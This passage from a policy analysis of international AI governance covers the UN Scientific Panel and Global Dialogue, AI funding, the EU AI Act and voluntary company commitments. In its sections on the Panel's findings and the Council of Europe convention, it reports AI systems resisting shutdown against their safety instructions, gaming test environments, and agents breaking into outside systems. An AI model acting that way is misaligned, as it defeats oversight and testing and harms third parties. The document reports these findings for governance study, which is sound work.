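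The counterargument is that building skills in 190 states does not constrain a developer in another. Kenya's evaluators, however skilled, would have no right to enter a laboratory in California, see a model before its release or delay a training run. They can examine the product once it is on sale. If they find a serious fault, Kenya can keep the product out of its hospitals, but a developer that earns little there may leave the market rather than retrain the model. A large market has far more influence, which is one reason European rules get attention that a small country's rules do not.

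Capacity outside the leading countries has some value even against frontier risks. Anyone with the skills and enough computing power can examine an open-weight model, so a team in Nairobi or Jakarta may find a fault that the developer missed. The team could then warn a government that has power over the developer. But it would be able to contribute only information, and only after the model had been released.

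Both arguments are sound because they concern different rules. Local evaluators are essential for rules on how hospitals, banks and schools use AI. For rules on training and release, the most important evaluators are those working for a government with legal authority over the developer, which at present mainly means the United States or China.

The capacity-building the Assembly asks for, such as seminars and joint laboratories, is also rarely the kind this argument requires. The Secretary-General's minimum for a country starting out is skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy, international cooperation, basic policy and the technical conditions for safe experiments. A testing team could grow out of these, but the list does not include one. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's proposal to share evaluation tools, standard methods and case studies with more countries is closer to what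 the argument requires.

### What capacity-building has delivered

The largest sums have only been announced. In his July 2025 report, the UN Secretary-General lists a $60 billion fund that a summit on AI in Africa resolved to establish and €200 billion of investment launched by the European Union. He warns that many such plans are still preliminary and that several have no clearly identified source of money. Much of the money is also tied to one country or region. Even if the African fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including 10 of the least developed, might get nothing from recent announcements.

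His own proposal was a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions. It would help the least-equipped countries run their first AI projects within two to four years. Split evenly among the 92 states that the UN classes as vulnerable, $3 billion would give each about $33 million, enough for training and a modest computing centre but far too little to build a frontier model.

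The report suggests that technology companies might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions. The Secretary-General cites as an encouraging example the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, but governments made airlines collect it, whereas technology companies could decline to donate.

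Governments had asked for these financing options in the Compact, and the UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks the first milestone, submission of the report, as "Completed". Seven months after the report's date, Guterres was still asking for the fund itself. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at $3 billion, the top of the earlier range, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to A News' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). That comparison is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. The article reports no pledge from a company or a government.

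The UN's existing programmes mostly provide advice and training. The UN Development Programme assesses how ready countries are for AI, the International Telecommunication Union runs a coalition for AI skills, and UNESCO has a programme for public officials. The Secretary-General considers these programmes promising but thinks they need steadier funding and better coordination. He has proposed a platform where funders could align their work, and a channel for donated expertise, data and AI tools.

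Progress on access to computing power has been slower. The 2025 report recommends a small amount of local computing power for the poorest countries, supplemented by cloud services. In New Delhi, affordable computing power was still on the list of what the proposed fund would pay for. Five months later, in Shanghai, Guterres again warned that AI could widen global inequality without international cooperation (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

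## The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Neither body can make rules, but the Panel's first report is mainly about general-purpose AI, which the General Assembly's resolutions barely address.

### The advisory body's proposals

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary group of experts, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Scientific Panel traces both the panel and the dialogue to the group's 2024 final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The advisory body had asked for somewhat more than the Assembly later agreed to. It wanted a policy dialogue twice a year and a panel that would publish quarterly research digests as well as an annual report.

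The advisory body also considered recommending an international AI agency, but decided against it at that stage. People who propose such an agency often have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The advisory body added that if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. That condition is hard to apply because the report gave no measure of seriousness and left open who would judge it.

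### The Panel's members and tasks

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

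Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their term. They do not have to give up those interests, so a researcher employed by a frontier developer may sit on the Panel after declaring the job. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, although it calls for donations to the Panel to be made public. A stricter rule would have made it harder to appoint the people who know frontier models best, many of whom work or have worked for the firms that build them.

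The Panel's main task is to write an annual report analysing "existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, the Panel may write that testers cannot reliably detect deception in a certain kind of model, but not that governments should ban the release of such models. It may also publish shorter briefs on themes of its choice, consult outside experts, and update the Assembly up to twice a year. The United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records one such update on 19 June 2026.

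The restriction to "existing research" limits the Panel most. The resolution gives the Panel no right to examine an unreleased model or a developer's internal records, so its members depend on what companies, universities and testing institutes choose to publish or tell them.

The Panel also has little money of its own. The Secretary-General must provide its secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", and the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Amandeep Singh Gill, the envoy on technology, coordinates the secretariat through his UN office, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN review or approval.

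The AI Panel has more freedom over its text than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which needs governments to approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. The political drawback is that no government has endorsed anything the AI Panel writes, so a government can disown its work more easily than a climate summary it has approved.

Delegations negotiated these terms between January and August 2025. The second revision, dated 4 June, contained less detail about both bodies than earlier versions, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted. (CADE is a project that helps civil society groups follow digital policy.) The adopted text protects the Panel's independence mainly through the rules on personal capacity and disclosure. It contains no procedure for reviewing drafts or settling scientific disagreements, so the members have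 to write their own.

### The appointment vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Scientific Panel. The 40 on Guterres's list, 19 women and 21 men, came from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

On 12 February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

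The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to return to its core work on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* reports that the United States also refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

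The Panel cannot set rules, so the charge of regulation does not fit its mandate. The charge makes more sense as a worry about what might come later, since scientific assessments have sometimes helped lead to treaties, as they did for the ozone layer in the 1980s. Still, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus less than six months earlier, when the mandate was the same.

The complaint about transparency has more merit. The call had published criteria, and Guterres said that the ITU, UNESCO and Gill's office reviewed the candidates. But the resolution does not require anyone to explain why these 40 people made the list and more than 2,500 others did not.

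Several supporters of the Panel also made requests or raised concerns. Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures, which would fill the gap in the resolution. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and recalled the group's wish for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the Russian member, who in its view had close links to Russian state institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against that member alone.

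### What the Panel found

The members first met on 3 March 2026. They elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment outside the UN, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. When the panel launched its report on 1 July, Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half and that its figures ran up to May, according to a United Nations transcript.

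In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel focused mainly on general-purpose AI because companies are now deploying it at scale, and gave particular attention to AI agents.

An agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal using the tools it has. If a programmer asks one to repair a fault, it can search the files, rewrite the code, run it and try again without asking at each step. The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. The study covers only software, and the Panel says elsewhere that AI is still unreliable at complex, multi-step projects.

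The most serious findings in the UN Panel's report concern control. According to the report, there are no reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems, and no scientific guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions. Evidence of agents violating their instructions is accumulating. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers usually design such experiments to elicit this behaviour, so the results are better evidence that it is possible than of how often it would occur in an office.

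Leading systems are also getting better at recognising test environments, and some tests have produced misleading results that would favour a system's continued operation. This is arguably worse than the previous finding because it weakens the usual remedy, testing before deployment, which Resolution 78/265 encourages. A developer could test conscientiously and still release a dangerous model if the model behaves well only when there are signs of a test.

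The Panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", for instance if novices misuse AI in cybersecurity or biotechnology. The Assembly had avoided the word "catastrophic" in its resolutions. The Panel's use of the word does not commit the UN, because the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or any government.

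The Panel found many efforts to govern AI but little evidence that they work. Dozens of instruments for building ethics and human rights into AI systems are in use, but they are fragmented, and hardly anyone measures their effects. A few corporations do much of this work. Institutions that could assess models independently "remain embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to examine a frontier model. Some leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds, but each developer sets its own.

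Ressa described the report as the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. The text is slightly more cautious, describing a "broad consensus" in which no member is expected to endorse every point. Even so, experts from the United States, China, Russia and Iran accepted these findings on loss of control, a level of agreement their governments have not reached.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to choose good rules, but may act too late if they wait for it. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". It arises because each step between a new model and a new rule takes time. Researchers must get access to the model, find a problem, confirm it and publish. The Panel must then read their work and agree on what it means before a parliament or an international meeting can begin to respond.

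If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the Panel reports, it grows three- to eightfold in the year between annual reports. Governments reading the 2026 report in early 2027 would therefore be learning about systems well behind the newest ones.

Acting early also has drawbacks. A law written in early 2023 for chatbots that only answer questions would have missed much of what matters about agents. The dilemma is worse when a mistake cannot be undone. If a chatbot gives poor medical advice, a regulator can collect cases for a year and then order a correction. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, an order a year later comes too late to reverse the release.

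The Panel can shorten the delay with its briefs, but its mandate also adds to the delay because members may only analyse existing research. Later in July 2026, after the report came out, OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems, a kind of failure the report had described only in general terms.

At the launch, a reporter asked Bengio and Ressa why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence. Ressa added that governments in Washington, Beijing and Manila could all use the report because it did not prescribe anything.

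This is a good reason for separating science from politics, but the separation only helps if someone makes the political decisions. The Panel is well placed to judge whether AI's risks have become more serious, which was the advisory body's condition for an AI agency, but even if it finds that they have, it is not allowed to tell states to create the agency. Ressa said that prescribing was for the Dialogue, which would meet the following week. But according to the FAQ, the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body" either.

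### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share experience, for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides. The list of topics begins with safe, secure and trustworthy AI and does not mention frontier models. The topics that follow are capacity gaps, AI's wider social and economic effects, compatibility between national approaches, human rights, human oversight, and open software, data and models.

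The two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, began consultations in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents to a UN consultation are not a representative sample of the public, but this contrast is consistent with the Assembly's resolutions, whose emphasis on capacity-building reflects the priorities of governments more than those of companies, researchers and campaigners.

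The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' summary counts over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, a large majority of the world's governments attended. Tammsaar had hoped that the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment" (quoted in ITU, 2026), a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945.

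Much of the discussion concerned dependence on foreign technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the difficult choice many countries face between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese models. For a ministry facing that choice, the pressing questions are who can cut off its service and whether it can adapt a model to local languages. These questions concern frontier developers as suppliers, and answering them would not establish whether a model was safe to release.

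According to the United Nations page on the Dialogue, the organisers combined safety with the compatibility of national approaches on the programme. Costa Rica made one of the most practical proposals. In a United Nations transcript, its speaker asks governments to agree, before the 2027 Dialogue, on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and ways to evaluate AI in several languages. Countries could later recognise one another's tests and audits.

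Common terms for AI incidents would be useful for governing general-purpose AI even without new duties for developers. One country's regulator may record an incident as a software fault while another country's would record it as misuse, so nobody can combine their figures. Common terms would improve the Panel's evidence, and any future treaty could use them too.

Individual speakers went further. Notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) record that the Greek ambassador, Ioannis Ghikas, spoke of embedding values in frontier models, and that another participant called for a pathway towards an AI governance agency.

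Such ideas left little trace in the areas of agreement. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
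- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life cycle of AI.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform".

None of the four areas mentions frontier models, testing before release or loss of control, although the Panel had presented findings on all three less than a week earlier. The closest is the general reference to risk in the first area. The co-chairs were describing where views were converging, so a subject may be missing because delegations disagreed about it rather than because nobody raised it.

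The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* is more critical. The Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, argues that participants acknowledged problems such as concentration and corporate responsibility but seldom made clear who was responsible. Its examples include frontier companies' role in developing increasingly powerful and potentially harmful systems. It also regrets that warfare was largely absent, though resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the Dialogue.

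### The "common understandings" of 2027

Governments adopted nothing in Geneva. The programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* describes the closing plenary as an opportunity to reflect on the key messages. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a somewhat stronger task because its co-chairs must hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance".

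CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that earlier drafts would have produced something weightier. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) gives the date of the third revision.

| Version | Planned result | How governments would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Third revision, 24 June 2025 | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance | Adoption by the Assembly |
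| Fourth revision | A "declaration reflecting common understandings" | Negotiations led by the co-facilitators of the Compact's review |
| Final text, 26 August 2025 | "Common understandings", with no set form | Consultations led by the co-chairs of the second Dialogue |

The planned resolution was contentious in the negotiations, and the version that survived is weaker in both form and procedure. Delegations negotiating a declaration dispute each line because their governments will have to stand behind it, whereas the co-chairs of a consultation can write a short paper on points that nobody rejects. The final text does not specify what happens if governments fail to agree.

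"Priority areas" is a broad term, however, and the resolution does not prevent governments from naming the testing of frontier models as one. The Panel's next annual report, due at the same meeting, could strengthen the case for doing so. The common understandings would then feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. A sentence on frontier models in them would not be binding, but it would give the review agreed wording on a subject that the Assembly has so far avoided.

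The Assembly may also consider at that review whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference. The first Panel members serve until 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could change the Panel's mandate during their terms. Supporters could ask for a regular budget or access to unreleased models, and opponents could try to narrow the work or end it. The resolution sets no expiry date, so both bodies presumably continue if the Assembly does nothing.

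### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia put forward a draft on support for the Panel and the Dialogue without waiting for the review. The Second Committee approved it in late November 2026, and the plenary was due to consider it that December. The draft would confirm the UN as a place for states to discuss how civilian AI can serve development. It also warns against monopoly and calls for wider access to AI for developing countries. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy permanent representative, said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain countries and corporations, Коммерсантъ reports. Published accounts of the draft's 13 paragraphs mention no duty for developers to test or restrain their models.

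The committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes, which took that figure from the UN press release. The result was much closer than the February vote on the Panel's members, but the two votes were on different questions. Canada, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and the European Union had all welcomed the Panel but objected to the Russian text. Only the United States and Paraguay are known to have voted no both times.

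Most of the objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (probably the Compact's review) before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself proved there was no consensus. Russia answered that its text did not duplicate any process.

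The procedural argument has merit. The Assembly had asked the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to find common understandings, and a resolution six months earlier could settle some of these before the Dialogue met. Mexico evidently shared part of this concern. It voted for the draft but asked other states to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue.

The United States objected to the draft's content, saying that it favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally. Cuba defended the draft's aims, arguing that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting its rules.

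Zambia abstained for a more practical reason, though it had hosted a meeting on AI capacity-building with China two years earlier and might have been expected to support the draft. Its delegate explained that developing countries still had no secured funds to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. Resolution 79/325 leaves their travel costs to voluntary donors, and another statement of support for the Dialogue would not pay for their travel to New York.

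## How other international instruments treat general-purpose AI

Several other international texts deal with general-purpose models far more directly than the General Assembly's resolutions do. They can be compared by whom they bind, whether they mention general-purpose models, what they require of developers before release, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. The Assembly's civilian resolutions bind nobody, mention large language models only in passing, encourage states to promote testing, and provide for no checks or penalties. Only the European Union's AI Act has firm provisions on all five points, and it is the law of a regional union rather than an agreement between the countries that build frontier models.

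### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Under this soft-law instrument, states should introduce impact assessments that identify the risks of AI systems, and they report periodically to UNESCO on what they have done. UNESCO can publish advice in response but cannot penalise a government or a company.

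*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) groups the Recommendation with other early texts that deal with "AI systems" and distinguish between them, if at all, by use. This focus on use makes the Recommendation firmer than the Assembly's resolutions in one respect. UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, whereas the Assembly's clause on ceasing to use certain systems lists no specific practices. But these limits apply only to uses. A ministry following the Recommendation might assess a chatbot for its welfare offices, but it would examine the underlying model only as far as the supplier allowed.

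The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The United States, Canada, Japan and several Latin American countries helped negotiate it.

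The Council of Europe's convention is a legally binding type of instrument, but in late October 2026 it did not yet bind anyone because it had not entered into force. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Albania was the latest to sign, in June (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States signed under President Biden on the day the convention opened for signature but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

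The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Once this requirement is met, three months must pass, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. If four more signatories, including three member states, completed their ratifications on 15 December 2026, the three months would end on 15 March 2027 and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April.

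Once it does, the parties will have to make sure public authorities assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, keep those assessments up to date, and give people a way to complain. The parties may also ban certain applications.

Each party can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly to private actors or address the same risks through other measures of its own. Overheid.nl records three declarations on this choice: Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, and the EU will apply the obligations by enforcing its own AI Act. The treaty therefore adds little to what the Act already requires of a developer selling in Europe.

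The convention is also limited in what it could do about a model before release. It excludes research and development, except where testing a system may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its checking mechanism, a Conference of the Parties made up of government officials, can make findings and recommendations but cannot impose fines.

The research exception may turn out to be wider than its drafters expected. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A test in which an agent breaks into a stranger's computer plausibly interferes with that person's rights, so a party to the convention could treat it as covered.

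Schwab and colleagues conclude that the convention creates no duty aimed at general-purpose AI, because it defines AI systems in general terms, its risk provisions address AI at large rather than what general-purpose models can do, and it does not mention loss of control or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had negotiated or signed it, and in their view none took on such a duty by doing so.

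Article 2 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, in the text that PACE (the Council's parliamentary assembly) received, defines AI systems in much the same way as the UN Panel does, and a chat application clearly fits that definition. The treaty's duties will therefore apply to products built on general-purpose models as they apply to a program that sorts benefit claims. However, the treaty places no extra duties on a model that thousands of products share. It probably could not have included many, since the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) notes that the treaty "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI.

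### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Unlike a treaty, it binds companies directly, including foreign ones that put a model on the European market. It has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which it defines by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently.

The chapter sets two tiers of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have much heavier duties. A model falls into this tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

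A developer can estimate that figure before training begins. For each small piece of text (a token) the network processes, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four operations more. Training therefore takes about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. A model with 500 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, six times the threshold.

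Compute is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to danger, since better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no fixed compute threshold, because the frontier moves. The Act partly allows for this problem by letting the European Commission place a model below the compute threshold in the upper tier, and by letting the provider of a model above the threshold argue that it does not belong there.

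Under Article 55, providers in the upper tier must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details of these broad duties. Its safety and security chapter lists the systemic risks to look for, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. It also calls for providers to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and sets staged deadlines for reporting incidents. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

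The Code's legal value is lower than its detail suggests. A signatory may rely on it to show compliance, but Schwab and colleagues stress that only an official harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), the first harmonised standard under the Act, cited in the EU's Official Journal in October 2026, concerns quality management for "high-risk" systems. The EU has also removed the Commission's power to make a code valid for everyone. So the most detailed rules on frontier models in the study of twenty jurisdictions apply only to companies that agreed to them, and the others must satisfy Article 55 another way.

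The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But the Act does not require developers to get the Office's approval before release. Article 55 does not require an outside tester either, though the Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for qualified ones and found none.

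The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. After only a few months, it is too early to tell whether the Office will use these powers against a large American company. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The first serious use of the powers will be better evidence of whether enforcement is viable than anything available so far.

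### The G7's Hiroshima code

In October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models. Schwab and colleagues consider the code the first multilateral text to set its scope by capability. It came five months before the General Assembly's first AI resolution, so the sponsors of that resolution could have used it as a model.

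The code's eleven voluntary actions begin with testing before and after release, by the developer's own staff and by independent outsiders. The risks it lists include help with weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves. Its other actions include reporting incidents, publishing what systems can and cannot do, and protecting model weights.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a scheme in which companies answer a long questionnaire about how they follow the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers, so anyone can compare one company's testing with another's, but nobody audits the answers. A company that overstated its security would risk only embarrassment if an employee or a journalist contradicted it, and it could avoid that risk by not answering.

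### The Seoul commitments and later summits

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for the levels of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below them. No other instrument outside the EU goes as far on this point. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later, but DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

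The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. The commitments also contain no procedure for a company that changes its mind, so it can raise a threshold, publish the new version and still technically comply.

The summits moved on to other subjects, and their names changed from the AI Safety Summit (Britain, 2023) to the AI Action Summit (France, February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit (India, February 2026). The companies' frameworks were due by the Paris summit, but the declaration governments prepared there was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. No later summit has produced a company pledge as strict as the conditional promise not to deploy that companies made in Seoul.

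### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of eight commitments, made to the Biden administration from July 2023. It used a detailed rubric for each commitment and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

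The study measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it would also get a zero. The 17% therefore probably understates how secure the weights are. But it is a fair measure of how much outsiders can confirm, and a voluntary promise that they cannot check gives governments little to rely on.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would score 52%, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor already does. The most common gaps included failing to quantify the risk a company would tolerate and failing to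 say which capabilities would make it pause development.

These scores rate the quality of the documents, not how well companies follow them. The standard is also demanding, because AI developers lack the decades of accident data that aviation has. Still, the main promise at Seoul was to stop at a threshold, and if a framework sets no clear threshold, it is hard to show that the company has broken that promise. Most signatories did publish a framework, which was the easiest commitment to meet, but eight of the twenty had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment.

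### Safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Governments have also set up bodies that can test frontier models. The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, which do not include China, compare methods and have run tests together.

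Britain's AI Security Institute is the most active tester in the study of twenty jurisdictions. It checks what frontier models can do, attacks their safeguards and measures "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could achieve without it. Uplift is arguably what matters most for weapons, because a model that only repeats a textbook adds nothing for someone who already has the book. Schwab and colleagues found only two texts in the sample that call for uplift tests: the EU Code and the British institute's description of its own methods.

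The institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research work under similar voluntary arrangements, and report that their access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. If an institute elsewhere discovered a serious danger a week before a model's release, it could only tell the company and its own government.

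The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit. It covers only general-purpose AI, a narrower scope than the UN Panel's mandate. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Like the Panel, it makes no policy recommendations. It imposes no obligations and includes no compliance checks, but it gave regulators a shared account of the risks before the UN had one. Schwab and colleagues took part of their definition of loss of control from it.

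### The US–China channel

In September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The next exchange was due by November.

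This is the only arrangement discussed here between the two governments with direct power over nearly all frontier developers. It also has the least substance, since they have announced only a way to talk, with no duties for companies and nothing that applies before a release. It most resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline limited no weapons but made a misunderstanding less likely.

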